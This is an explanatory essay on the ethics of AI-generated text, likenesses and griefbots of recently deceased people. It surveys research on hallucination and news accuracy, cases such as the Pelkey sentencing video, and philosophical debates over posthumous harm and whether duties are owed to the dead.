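# What AI systems owe to the recently dead and their families

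## What can AI systems make about people who have died?

AI systems can write about people who have died, make realistic images and recordings of them, and imitate them in conversation. Startups, campaigners and grieving relatives already use AI systems in these ways. This raises an old philosophical question, whether anything that happens after a death can be bad for the person who died. It also raises newer questions about what bereaved families may demand, what the law protects, and how the companies behind the systems should behave. All these questions are most pressing for the recently dead, meaning people whose close relatives and friends are still mourning them.

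Suppose a ferry engineer dies in an engine-room fire on a Tuesday. On Friday the editor of a local news site asks an AI system for a feature about the engineer's life, a short video in which he thanks the crewmates who tried to save him, and a chatbot, built from his public posts, that readers can ask about the fire. Investigators have not yet found the cause, and nobody has spoken to his wife. His will covers only his house and savings.

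### Text

A language model is a program that continues text. In pretraining, its developers train it on an enormous amount of text until it predicts well which words are likely to come next. Further training teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions. Many chatbots also search the web and add the results to the model's input. The same process produces obituaries, news features and one-line answers to "how did he die?"

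Prediction favours sentences that fit, and a sentence can fit perfectly well without being true. Features about engineers usually mention a home town, a first job and a hobby, so a model will tend to supply them whether or not it has any record of this engineer's. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out how often this should happen. They considered facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model cannot infer from anything else. Let sr be the share of training examples whose fact appears only that once. With probability of at least 99%, a model fresh from pretraining then has

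error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers available to any question (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small, and the other two corrections nearly vanish for birthdays in a large body of text. So if a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Their example of a place where a birthday might appear just once is an obituary. Einstein's birthday is safe, in other words, and the ferry engineer's is not.

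Later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", so this bound does not make false statements inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a developer who wants a high score has reason to train a model that guesses.

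When someone has died this week, an AI system's training text ends before the death, so the system has to get everything about the death from search. In mid-2025, 22 public broadcasters put the same news questions to several AI assistants, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) found major accuracy problems in 20% of the answers, including invented details and outdated information. The Standard reported in *AI not a reliable source of news EU media study says* that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as Pope to at least one broadcaster after he had died and Leo XIV had replaced him. Gemini also repeated a comedian's joke about Elon Musk as fact.

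Those assistants are now well over a year old, and newer tests have found better results. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reported on a trial with falsehoods that China, Iran and Russia had spread. Chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some still presented outdated information as current. These better results may not apply to the engineer. Many competent pages cover state propaganda and public policy, so a model can compare a claim against them. A private person who died three days ago may have only a funeral notice and two hurried news reports, and if one of those is wrong, there is little to check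 it against.

### Synthetic likenesses

A synthetic likeness is an AI-made image, video or voice recognisable as a particular real person. Its makers start with a model that has learned how faces move or how speech sounds from many examples. They then give it samples of one person, which steer the output towards that person (developers call this conditioning). For a voice, a recording supplies the pitch, timbre and accent, and the model can then turn any typed sentence into speech that sounds like the speaker. For a video, photographs determine the face and the model generates the movement.

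The samples can be very small. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (Spitale and Germani, 2025) describes Chinese startups that turned a single uploaded photo into a moving, speaking avatar for as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars. At the expensive end, the technology company SenseTime used voice and video recordings of its founder, Tang Xiao'ou, to make a digital clone that gave a speech months after his death. The model fills in whatever the samples lack with what is typical of other people. If no photograph shows the engineer laughing, the model will still generate a laugh for him, which his wife might recognize as wrong but readers of the news site could not.

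A likeness can also mislead when the face and voice are perfect, because somebody else chose the words. In 2025 the family of Christopher Pelkey, whom a man had shot dead in a road-rage incident in Arizona, played an AI-made video of him at the sentencing hearing. *'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) reports that they made it from family photos and a YouTube video, and that his sister, Stacey Wales, wrote the script. Wales said that she left out anything she was not sure her brother would say, so she did not have him forgive the man who shot him. But the avatar did tell the defendant "I believe in forgiveness" (quoted in *The Many Faces of Indeterminacy in Interactive Deadbots*, Kozlovski, Harbinja and Dobbe, 2026), and Spitale and Germani describe it as addressing the shooter "with forgiving words". Wales's careful distinction between believing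 in forgiveness and forgiving the shooter was lost on the audience. The judge imposed a harsher sentence than the prosecution had asked for. In September 2026 an appeals court overturned the sentence, calling it a "fundamental error" to have allowed and relied on the video.

Most people who make such clips take less trouble than Wales did. Anyone with a consumer app can now make one for fun, as users of OpenAI's Sora did with dead celebrities in 2025.

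### Conversation

A griefbot is an AI system that converses in the manner of a particular dead person. It is also called a deadbot, thanabot or generative ghost. The person whose messages, recordings or images go into it is called the data donor.

Some products that look like griefbots only play back recordings. *The Sound of Grief*, a paper on reproducing the voices of the dead, describes the funeral of an 87-year-old woman whose image answered mourners' questions on a screen. The software picked each answer from clips she had recorded. Kozlovski and colleagues place the services HereAfter AI and StoryFile in this group. Such a system can choose an unsuitable clip, but it cannot generate statements the person never recorded.

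*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) coined the term in its title for systems that produce novel content instead of repeating what a person made while alive. Kozlovski and colleagues describe how these systems are usually built. A general language model provides fluent speech. The builder either trains the model further on the dead person's data or gives it a collection of documents to consult, then adds filters that block certain topics or words. The output is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. A family could approve Pelkey's script line by line before anyone saw it, but no one can approve in advance everything that a griefbot will produce.

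AI systems that represent the dead can be built with a lot of personal data or almost none. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda built an early griefbot from the text messages of a friend, Roman Mazurenko, who had died in an accident. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) used much less. Each of their 16 participants wrote a brief description of a dead relative or friend, covering personality and style of speech. An operator gave the description to GPT-4, told it to speak either as the dead person or about them in the third person, and lightly edited the replies before passing them on. Neither version used anything the dead person had written, and participants still cared more about emotional resonance than factual accuracy.

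Many people now do the same at home with ordinary chatbots. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 users in China, 17 of whom had used the general-purpose chatbot Doubao. The users chose what material to provide. One supplied a friend's habitual phrases, others used voice recordings, and one woman left out whatever she thought her grandmother would have wanted to keep within the family. When the same woman later showed the bot an old photo, it replied with a story about a windy day when she had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it round her grandmother's neck instead. She could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the bot had invented it, and only her grandmother could have confirmed it.

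A griefbot's replies can therefore be false in two ways. A reply may describe an event that never happened, as the scarf story perhaps did. A reply in the first person also implies that the dead person would say it, when that person said nothing of the kind. Better data reduces the first kind of error but not the second, because a griefbot that gets every fact right still generates statements in someone's name.

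### Who is involved

The engineer is the subject of all three outputs and the data donor for the chatbot. The editor, who makes the request, is the user. The site's readers are the audience, who did not ask for any of it and may not realise what they are looking at. The engineer's wife, parents and friends are the bereaved. His estate is whoever legally manages what he left, perhaps a brother named as executor in the will, who may disagree with the wife. "Developer" often covers two companies, one that trains the underlying model and another that sells a service built on it.

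In private use, one person has several of these roles. A daughter who builds a griefbot of her mother is user, audience, mourner and perhaps executor, so any conflict is between what she wants and what her mother wanted. More conflicts arise when different people have these roles. Joaquin Oliver was a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting. His parents first used an AI recreation of him in private, to hear his voice again. The journalist Jim Acosta then interviewed it in public, before an audience of strangers, as part of the parents' campaign for gun control.

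### What sets the recently dead apart

Organisations that treat the recently dead as a special group rarely define "recently". One exception is Find a Grave (2022), a website that catalogues burials. It limits what its memorial pages show about anyone who died in the past three months, because relatives had been distressed to find a page made by a stranger before they had had time to mourn. Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons requires editors to remove badly sourced contentious claims about living people at once, and extends this "in some cases" to the recently deceased. Grief does not follow a fixed timetable. In the study by Manning and colleagues, the deaths had occurred from less than a year to more than twenty years earlier.

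The engineer's case differs from that of a man who died in 1916 because people who loved the engineer are alive and will probably read the feature. The facts are also still unsettled. If the chatbot tells a reader that he left a valve unsecured, that may be false, and the claim may reach the investigators, the insurer and his crewmates before anyone discovers the error. Neither man can correct the record, but historians have had a century to correct it for the man who died in 1916, whereas later writers and AI systems will draw on the first accounts of the engineer's death.

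Spitale and Germani point out that most dead people never explicitly agreed to a griefbot, and many died before they could have imagined one. Such cases may become less common. Kozlovski and colleagues build their discussion around a fictional woman who dies in 2040 after years of recording interviews for her own griefbot. Someone who dies in 2026 could in principle have left instructions, but few people have heard that they might need to, so it would be unwise to infer much if there are none.

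### Harming, wronging and upsetting

People who complain about AI and the dead tend not to distinguish between harming, wronging, and upsetting someone, though these can occur separately. Harming someone means making things go worse for them than they otherwise would have, wronging them means breaching a duty owed to them, and upsetting them means causing them distress.

If the feature accurately mentions the engineer's bankruptcy ten years ago, it may upset his wife, but it is far from obvious that it wrongs her. If it falsely describes him as negligent and the insurer delays her payment as a result, it harms her whether or not she reads it. If the editor promised to show her the draft and did not, he has wronged her, even if the feature is kind and she never finds out.

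Nothing can upset the engineer now that he is dead. Philosophers disagree about whether he can still be harmed, which they call posthumous harm. Whether anyone can still wrong him, say by making him appear to thank people he could not stand, is a separate question. Someone might hold that the dead cannot be harmed but that promises to them are still binding.

After fans made an unauthorised avatar of the late singer Qiao Renliang, his parents said, according to Spitale and Germani, that the video "exposed scars" and that nobody had obtained their consent. Their complaint combined two concerns, their own pain and their authority to decide. Neither is a concern on Qiao's behalf, although his parents may well have had one.

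Legal rights don't settle whether anyone is being wronged. The preamble to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, excludes the data of the dead, so a company could use that data without breaching the GDPR and still treat someone badly. A statute can also give heirs a right to payment for the use of a dead actor's face, whether or not the actor can be harmed.

The remaining question is who must act on whatever is owed. The editor made the request, but the service could decline it, and the company that supplies the underlying model could cut off the service, as OpenAI once did. In 2021 it became public that Joshua Barbeau had used a site called Project December to talk with a simulation of his fiancée eight years after her death. OpenAI temporarily ended the site's access to its GPT-3 model, citing concerns about bots that mimic real people without their explicit consent.

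## Can a person be harmed by what happens after their death?

A woman kept the accounts of a small charity for thirty years, and few things mattered more to her than her reputation for honesty. Two months after her death, a man with an old grudge uses a voice-cloning service and recordings of her speeches at annual meetings to make a clip in which she falsely confesses to stealing from the charity. The clip spreads, and her former colleagues believe it. She left no family, so no relative suffers because of it.

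The man has obviously behaved badly, but it is harder to say whether he has harmed her, since she was dead before he began. Many philosophers think the dead can be harmed, but Heathwood's impression in *Posthumous Harm* (2026), a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Harm*, is that most people think they can't.

The puzzle arises only if death is the end. If the treasurer survives in an afterlife and can hear about the clip, it can hurt her as slander hurts anyone. Heathwood therefore assumes that there is no afterlife, and also that people stop existing when they die rather than lasting for a while as corpses.

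Walter Glannon takes harming a person to mean making her worse off than she was. A woman who no longer exists may have no level of well-being to compare with her earlier one, so this definition alone could rule out harm after death. Fred Feldman suspected that "harm" might work in some such way, but thought that an event could still be *bad for* a person after her death. Whether it can is the more interesting question. It is separate from whether dying was bad for her, since someone can believe that death harmed her by taking away good years and also that nothing later can make things worse for her.

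### Harm that nobody feels

The main argument for posthumous harm begins with living people. In Heathwood's version it runs roughly like this:

1. An event can be bad for someone even if it has no effect on their experience.
2. If that is possible, an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for them.
3. Therefore, an event that happens after someone's death can be bad for them.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle reports a common belief that good and bad things can happen to the dead, just as they can happen to a living person who does not know about them. His examples are honour, dishonour and the fortunes of one's children. He thought that such events harm people much less after death than similar ones do during their lives.

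Thomas Nagel gave the usual modern example of an unfelt harm in 1970. A man's friends betray him, mock him behind his back and despise him, but are polite to his face. He never finds out and never suffers for it. Nagel thought this was still a misfortune for the man. He argued that discovering a betrayal makes people unhappy because betrayal is bad for them, and that it would be odd to say betrayal is bad only because discovering it hurts.

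Anyone who denies that the man is worse off probably accepts the experience requirement, the claim that an event can be good or bad for someone only if it affects their experience. The requirement has some appeal, since it is hard to see how something could benefit a person without affecting her in any way. Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment casts doubt on it. The machine stimulates the brain so that a person floating in a tank seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Many people judge that they would be better off outside the tank, with a real novel and a real friend, even if the two lives felt exactly the same.

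Dees (2019), in *Primum Non Nocere Mortuis*, adds a more ordinary case. Aunt Amy is near the end of her life and does not know that her charming son is a cocaine addict whose employer fired him for incompetence. If only experience counts, the news can only make her life worse, yet people find it hard to decide whether to tell her. A defender of the experience requirement could reply that the difficulty is about honesty, not Amy's welfare. A similar reply could be made about the machine, because people may want real friends and real work for reasons besides their own good. The reply is less convincing for the betrayed man. Dees imagines that on learning the truth he would say he had thought he had a good life and was wrong, which is a remark about how his life had been going for him.

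Some philosophers defend a looser version of the requirement. Silverstein argued that the betrayal affects the man because he *could* discover it. John Martin Fischer replied that the betrayal seems just as bad in hypothetical cases where discovery is impossible.

### The missing subject

A reader can accept that the living can be harmed without knowing it and still deny that the dead can be harmed. A man whose friends secretly betray him still exists. Scarre, in *Speaking of the Dead*, thinks that arguments from unfelt harm miss the main difficulty, which is that the dead lack existence as well as awareness.

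This is the missing subject problem, and it goes back to Epicurus, who used it to argue that death is nothing to fear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002, last revised July 2026) quotes his remark that "when death is present, then we are not". By the same reasoning, the clip could not harm the treasurer, because he no longer existed when it was made.

Jeff McMahan called the principle behind this the existence requirement. It holds that a person can be the subject of a misfortune only if he exists when it occurs. But the cause of a misfortune can come before its victim exists. A company that dumps toxic waste near a house may harm a child born there two years later. Heathwood therefore restricts the principle to events that are intrinsically bad for someone, meaning bad in themselves and not merely through their results. The dumping is bad for the child because it leads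 to an illness, and the child exists when the illness occurs. The clip cannot harm the treasurer in this way, because he has no later life for it to affect.

### What makes anything bad for a person?

Hedonists, including Epicurus, hold that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for people in themselves. The dead feel neither, and nobody can change what they felt while alive, so hedonism rules out posthumous harm. Heathwood points out that anyone who finds posthumous harm absurd can count this in hedonism's favour, and Ben Bramble has defended hedonism on that basis. Feldman developed an unusual version that leaves a little room for posthumous harm, because it makes the value of a pleasure depend partly on whether the thing enjoyed is true. If the treasurer enjoyed thinking that people would always remember her as honest, the clip makes that pleasure worth less.

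Desire theorists hold that it is good for people to get what they want and bad for them not to, whether or not they know about it. If a father wants his daughter to be happy and she is, he has what he wants, even if she lives too far away for him ever to hear of it. Most people want something to happen after they die, even if only to be cremated, so standard desire theories allow that events after death can harm them.

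Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. If knowledge is one of the goods, false belief may be one of the bads, which Heathwood shows has an odd consequence. Suppose the actor Christopher Walken expects Quentin Tarantino to win at next year's Oscars, but dies before the ceremony. If Tarantino does not win, Walken's life contained one more false belief, and so one more bad thing. Dishonour is a more plausible addition to the list of bads. Kant may have held this view, since he wrote that someone who falsely repeats something evil about him a hundred years in the future "injures me right now". Peter Railton made the standard objection to objective lists, that something can hardly be good for a person if she would be indifferent to it even when she was rational and fully aware of it.

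### The living person as the victim

Most defenders of the idea of posthumous harm base it on desires. On the desire-frustration account, a state of affairs that comes about after someone's death harms her if it frustrates a desire she had, and it harms her because it does so. A desire is frustrated in this sense when the person does not get what she wanted, whether or not she feels frustrated. George Pitcher, whose 1984 paper "The Misfortunes of the Dead" shaped the modern debate, had important desires in mind, and roughly defined a misfortune as something "contrary to one or more of his important desires or interests" (quoted in Ott 2012, *Are There Duties to the Dead?*).

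As Hauskeller (2017) explains it, Pitcher solved the missing subject problem by identifying the victim as the person who used to be alive, whom philosophers call the antemortem person. Pitcher's example was slander. A living person wants his reputation to stay intact. If someone slanders him after his death, it was true all along that his wish would fail, and he is worse off for as long as he has the wish. Joel Feinberg, who published a similar view in the same year, also dated the harm from when a person acquires the interest that later events will defeat. On this view, the treasurer was worse off throughout the years in which she cared about her good name, though neither she nor anyone else suspected it.

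So a recording made after her death seems to have harmed her decades earlier. Critics have said that this requires backward causation, in which the cause comes after the effect. Heathwood responds with an example. Mia smokes a cigarette today and announces that it is her last, but five years later she smokes another. The later cigarette means that today's was not her last, so her claim was false, but it has no effect on today's cigarette, which burned just as it would have anyway.

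The treasurer's wish was also about the future. When her colleagues believe the clip, they make it true that she spent thirty years wanting something she was not going to get. This doesn't change anything that happened in those years. Some philosophers deny that claims about the future are true or false in advance, and they would say her wish became frustrated only when the clip spread. Heathwood thinks their view has other problems, but it does not involve backward causation either.

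James Stacey Taylor, the most thorough of the recent sceptics, grants that later events can settle earlier truths in this harmless way, but denies that harm works like that. According to Olick's (2013) review of Taylor's book, *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, Taylor argues that people can rightly describe a dead man as a murderer once proof turns up, but that the proof can't make him worse off, because it would have to affect him causally. Heathwood replies that both sides agree the clip makes the treasurer's lifelong desire a frustrated one. Desire theorists add that having a frustrated desire is bad for a person at the time she has it. Together, these claims imply that the treasurer was worse off while she was alive. Taylor can still reject the desire theorists' claim, but he would then be disputing a theory of well-being rather than objecting to backward causation.

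Joan Callahan had a different worry about timing. If the harm took place decades ago, the man who made the clip would seem to have been to blame decades ago, before he had done anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti's answer, that blame can begin with the act even if the harm began earlier, is good enough.

Glannon's objection is more basic. He thinks that harm has to be a real change for the worse in someone's body or mind, and the clip made no difference to the treasurer's body or mind. Dees compares the supposed harm to the fact that Shakespeare has now been dead for more than 400 years. That is a new truth about Shakespeare, but it is hard to see how such a change could hurt him. A difficulty with Glannon's test is that it also implies that the false friends did their victim no harm, since they changed nothing in his body or mind either.

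Scarre (2013), in *The Vulnerability of the Dead*, tests the Pitcher-Feinberg view against two lives. In the first, King Priam of Troy dies content while the Greek fleet is still at sea. Everything he cares about will soon burn, and it would be strange to call his life a success just because he died before it happened. In the second, a painter called Vin Gough longs for the critics' approval, never gets it and dies miserable in a garret. Years later the critics decide that he was one of the most innovative painters of his day. The view seems to imply that his life had been going better than he thought, which is hard to believe of a man so unhappy.

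Scarre thinks well-being has both felt and unfelt parts, and each story draws attention to a different one. Whether each man gains or loses after his death also depends on what he wanted. A Priam who cared only about his own comfort loses nothing when Troy falls after his death, while a painter who worked confidently for posterity gains when posterity admires him. The treasurer is more like Priam in the original story, since she wanted a lasting good name and would not have been satisfied with merely believing she had one.

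### Harm after death, or at no time

It seems more natural to say that the clip is bad for the treasurer when people hear it. In the 1970s Feinberg defended a view like this, arguing that a person's interests can outlast her and that posthumous events harm the interests themselves. He had given it up by 1984 because it sounded "as if each interest were a little person in its own right". Daniel Sperling has since proposed that a non-material "Human Subject" always exists and can suffer the harm, and Christopher Frugé once suggested that people carry on after death as abstract objects. Heathwood asks how harm to any such thing would be harm to the woman who died. He also doubts that something without consciousness can be well or badly off.

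Dees treats a person's life as a kind of object that she makes and that survives her, so others can damage it after she dies. He compares it to Michelangelo's *Pietà*, which a man attacked with a hammer in 1972. Biographers already study lives as things separate from the people who lived them. On this view, the clip damages the treasurer's life when it circulates, so it does not have to affect anything in the past. Dees accepts that the clip does not affect her well-being, which he thinks depends on experience, but this makes it unclear whether damaging her life harms *her*. Belliotti also believes that a life can lose value after its owner has died, but he concludes that, strictly speaking, this does not harm the person.

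Harriet Baber rejects the existence requirement and does not rely on a survivor. On her view, and on Frugé's more recent one, the clip is bad for the treasurer now, although she no longer exists. Baber dates the harm of any frustrated desire to the time when the desired event should have happened. Heathwood objects with the case of Fabienne, who only recently became a baseball fan and wishes that the Los Angeles Dodgers had won the 2018 World Series, which they lost. Baber's dating implies that Fabienne was worse off in 2018, before she cared about the team. Pitcher's dating avoids that result but is also awkward because, as Steven Luper notes, people who want something do not usually think they have got it until it happens.

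One could also say that the clip is bad for her, but at no particular time. Nagel suggested that a person can have a definite place in time even though the good and bad things that befall him do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia, in discussing the badness of death, explains that calling an event bad for someone overall may just mean that her life as a whole contains less good than it would have otherwise. Such a comparison is like the fact that six is less than seven, which does not change from day to day.

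Still, some harms obviously occur at particular times. A headache is bad for someone while it lasts, and ridicule seems bad for a living victim while it is happening. Heathwood thinks that philosophers who treat posthumous ridicule alone as bad at no time are making a dubious exception to save their theory.

### Wishes that seem not to count

If every frustrated desire harmed the person who had it, too many things would count as harms. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting him to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit knowing. An unrestricted desire theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he found implausible.

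Parfit's solution was to count only desires about one's own life. Another is to count only aims, meaning things the person has done something to bring about. David Papineau would also leave out desires for things that are not worth wanting, such as spending one's life counting blades of grass. The treasurer's wish passes all these tests because it is about her, it is sensible, and she worked for it for thirty years. A woman who devotes herself to saving Venice is a harder case, because her aim is not about herself, and Douglas Portmore argues that only desires about one's own life affect one's welfare.

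Mark Overvold set a stricter limit on which desires count. He thought that events after a person stops existing are too remote to affect her interests, so he counted only desires for events that require her to exist when they occur. People can think well of the treasurer whether or not she exists, so her wish to be well thought of after her death does not count. Overvold's rule shows that a desire theorist can consistently deny posthumous harm, but it gives little reason to do so, because he adopted it partly to get that result. Heathwood concludes that philosophers probably cannot first settle which theory of well-being is true and then use it to decide whether the dead can be harmed, because their existing views about the dead affect which theory seems true.

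Richard Brandt raised a more serious difficulty, which is that people can lose a desire before the time comes to fulfil it. In his example, his six-year-old son wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. By fifty the son will have long since lost the wish, and nobody planning the birthday would give it any weight. A wish about what happens after one's death has also gone by the time anyone could fulfil it. Ernest Partridge argued on similar grounds that thwarting a desire can harm someone only while she still has it. That principle explains why the son's old wish does not matter, but it also rules out every case of posthumous harm that depends on desire.

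Parfit answered that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. For example, a person who wants to go for a walk later usually wants to go only if she still feels like it when the time comes. The boy's wish is probably conditional in this way, but the treasurer's was not, because her wish for a good name was never limited to the time she would be alive to want it.

Heathwood objects that the boy might have insisted, at six, that he wanted the ride even if he had lost interest by fifty. His wish would then be unconditional, yet the man of fifty still seems to lose nothing by skipping the ride.

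Perhaps it matters why the desire has gone. Unlike the boy, the treasurer never changed her mind. Heathwood answers that it would still seem fine to ignore the boy's wish if he had lost it through a blow to the head, which is not a change of mind. This counterexample is weaker than it looks. The man with the head injury is still alive and has his own wishes about how to spend his birthday, and attention to those may make the old wish seem idle. The treasurer has no newer wishes to replace the old one.

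The remaining reply is that skipping the ride does harm the man, but the harm lies in his childhood, where he can reasonably ignore it. People do seem to care less about their past than their future. Parfit imagined a hospital patient who does not know whether he had ten hours of agony yesterday and has forgotten it, or will have one hour of agony tomorrow. The patient hopes he has already had the ten hours.

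This saves the desire-frustration account but has a serious drawback, because the treasurer's harm also lies in the past and everyone could ignore it too. Heathwood gives some reasons to resist this conclusion. Other people may have no reason to share the patient's preference, and the preference makes more sense for pain than for failed projects. Past harms might also matter somewhat, even if future ones matter more.

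### The sceptics

Partridge argued in 1981 that an interest must matter to someone, and that when the person who holds it dies, nobody is left for it to matter to. The events that would have fulfilled the interest may still happen, but in his view they no longer have a point. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes his claim that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life".

He also saw that the living victim of a secret slander is in much the same position as the dead victim, and he concluded that neither is harmed. He suggested that people resist this conclusion about the living victim because they cannot quite believe that he will never learn of the lies through a cold stare or a missing invitation. They also know about the lies themselves, and they mistake their own point of view for the victim's. He still thought that slandering the dead was wrong, and even that it could wrong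 them.

Partridge explains the living case well, and his explanation should lower our confidence in stories about secret betrayal. His claim about altering the past is a weaker objection. He was answering Feinberg's older view, on which interests survive their owners. Pitcher's version, published three years later, does not require anyone to change any part of a completed life.

In 1987, Callahan accepted both the experience requirement and the missing subject problem, so she would reject posthumous harm even if one of them failed. She aimed her objection about the date of blame at philosophers who try to avoid the missing subject problem by placing the harm in the victim's lifetime.

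Taylor goes further than Partridge. In his summary of the book, his "full-blooded epicureanism" combines three claims: death does not harm the person who dies, nothing afterwards can harm her, and nothing afterwards can wrong her. He is a hedonist about well-being, and he explains the common belief in posthumous harm by distinguishing harm *to* a person from harm *for* her. Harm to her makes her experience worse, while harm for her thwarts her interests, including interests in things she valued for reasons other than her own welfare. On this view, the clip would be harm for the treasurer, but the man would have done no harm to her.

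Olick suspects that this distinction doesn't matter, since people's projects are central to who they are even when those projects aren't aimed at their own welfare. He adds that anyone who challenges an established consensus bears the burden of persuasion. It is unclear who the challenger is here. Olick has in mind a consensus behind much of bioethics and its laws, while Heathwood's impression is that most people, asked directly, side with Taylor.

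According to Dees, Taylor thinks the betrayed man is harmed because he would have lived differently had he known of the betrayal. Dees objects that such harms would be everywhere. A school friend who would have gone out with the man if he had asked would have harmed him by not telling him so. The test also implies that the dead can be harmed, which Taylor denies. If a writer could learn today what readers will want in a hundred years, she might write differently, so their neglect of her would count as harming her.

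The dispute is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia's July 2026 revision calls the desire-based case for posthumous harm controversial, and Heathwood finds it "unsettling" that it is so hard to tell whether such harm is real, given how much depends on the answer. On the arguments so far, the objection from backward causation fails. The case for posthumous harm is only as strong as the case that the living can be harmed without feeling it, and Brandt's roller coaster example remains a difficulty for anyone who explains either kind of harm in terms of desire.

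### The false confession

For a hedonist, the man who made the clip did the treasurer no harm. If he had released it three months earlier, while she was alive, and her friends had stopped calling, he would have harmed her a good deal. This result is uncomfortable because it favours the coward who waits until his victim is dead. In *Speaking of the Dead*, Scarre describes a jealous Dr Smith who waits until Professor Jones is dead before accusing him of cheating in his research, and the delay doesn't seem to make Smith's conduct any better. A hedonist can still condemn Smith for malice and lying, and for the pain he causes Jones's widow. The treasurer left no widower, so a hedonist can condemn the man who made the clip only for malice and lying, and for any harm the clip does to the charity.

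Overvold's theory also implies that the clip did not harm her, because people could think well or badly of her without her existing. So does any theory that counts a desire only if it lasts until the time it would be fulfilled. Pitcher and Feinberg would say that the clip harmed her, and that she was worse off during the years when she cared about her name. Parfit's restriction to desires about one's own life leads to the same verdict. Baber would agree that the clip harmed her but would place the harm after her death. If dishonour belongs on the objective list, the clip was bad for her whether or not she minded, though defenders of the list have trouble saying when it was bad for her. Dees would say that the clip damaged her life but did not affect her well-being.

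On the desire-frustration account, whether the clip harms the treasurer depends largely on what she wanted. Scarre points out that some people care only that those closest to them keep a good opinion of them after they die, and that slander harms such people only if it reaches those few. If the treasurer cared only about her colleagues' opinion, a clip that fooled thousands of strangers but none of her colleagues would not frustrate her desire. If she wanted to be remembered as honest in the long run, and somebody exposes the forgery within a week, she may still get most of what she wanted.

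For the false confession, it does not matter that she never imagined anyone could fake her voice. She wanted people to believe she was honest, and a forged letter or a rumour would defeat that wish as surely as a cloned voice. People rarely foresee how their plans will fail. A man who wants his children to inherit his house does not get what he wanted if a flood destroys it, even if the flood comes from a dam nobody had thought of building in his lifetime.

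Suppose a charity clones a dead woman's voice to read out its accounts, accurately, with affection and without damaging her reputation. One theory holds that people can be harmed after death when their desires are frustrated. If she never formed a wish about how others might use her voice, the charity frustrates no desire of hers, unless she had a broader wish that covers the case, such as that nobody should put words in her mouth. Without such a wish, a defender of the theory would have to appeal to what she would have wanted if she had known about the technology. That is a large addition to a theory about the desires people actually had, and it is often impossible to check after a death.

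An objective-list theorist does not have this gap. Barbara Baum Levenbook argues that degradation is bad for people in itself. She gives the example of a woman who is sexually abused while in a coma, and who is degraded even if she is unaware of it. Levenbook thinks that the sexual abuse of a corpse degrades the person in the same way. If some uses of a dead woman's voice are degrading, they are bad for her even if she knew nothing about computers. It would take a separate argument to show that reading out the accounts is one of them.

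The account also gives the recently dead no special status. Scarre argues that because the victim is the person as she was when alive, the time since her death makes no difference in itself, so a lie about Cleopatra is in principle as serious as one about Princess Diana. But time usually matters because of what people want. Most care about the opinion of those who knew them and give little thought to strangers centuries away. A false confession that circulates two months after the treasurer's death, while her colleagues are still alive to believe it, is therefore much more likely to defeat her wish than one that circulates in 2200.

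Scarre accepts that the clip might not harm her if she had not cared what anyone thought of her after her death. But he finds some plausibility in Kant's view that the man who made it would still be wronging her.

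## Is anything owed to the dead if they cannot be harmed?

Kant thought that a person's good name could suffer after death. Mertens (2019) explains in *Bona Fama Defuncti in Kant's Rechtslehre* that, for Kant, whoever tarnishes it violates something that still belongs to the dead person. But Kant allowed criticism of the dead as long as it was true, as David Sussman points out in a *Journal of Free Speech Law* article excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

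People can wrong the living without harming them. If a neighbour lets himself into a woman's house, reads her diary, puts it back and never mentions it, she may be no worse off, but he had no right to do it. So even if nothing can harm the dead, it does not follow that people may treat them however they like. Anyone who thinks some ways of treating the dead are wrong has to explain where the duty to avoid them comes from and, if it is owed to somebody, to whom.

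The treasurer left colleagues who remembered her. Suppose instead that a piano tuner dies having outlived his family and friends. Shortly before his death, he asked his building's caretaker to burn his diaries, and she promised she would. Nobody else knows about the promise. A chatbot company now offers her a good price for the diaries, which it wants to use to build a character that will talk to customers under his name.

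### A duty to no one

Walter Ott, writing in Philosophy Now, denies that we have any duties to the dead. He imagines a Mrs White, who devoted much of her working life to a small laundromat, and her son Jimmy, who wonders after her death whether he may sell it. Ott asks to whom Jimmy could owe a duty to keep it going, since Mrs White no longer exists and her corpse does not care about the laundromat. This is the missing subject problem applied to duties instead of harms.

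Jeremy Wisnewski tried to show that denying duties to the dead has absurd consequences. Suppose Susie promises Jane that she will read a poem at Jane's funeral. If nobody has duties to the dead, Susie does nothing wrong by sleeping in that morning instead. Ott accepts this conclusion. He compares Susie to someone who promises to mow Ahmed's lawn over the summer, but Ahmed sells the house in June. That promise lapses because Ahmed no longer has an interest in the lawn, and Ott thinks Susie's promise lapses too because Jane no longer has an interest in anything. He allows that reading the poem would be nice, and that not reading it would show a dismissive attitude to who Jane used to be.

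The comparison is weak because selling the house unexpectedly removed the point of the promise, whereas Jane's death was the occasion the promise was made for. Susie could not have kept it earlier. If Jane's death cancels it, then Susie never promised anything that could have bound her, and neither did anyone else who has made a deathbed promise. Ott could accept that too, but it is a much bigger concession than excusing one missed poem.

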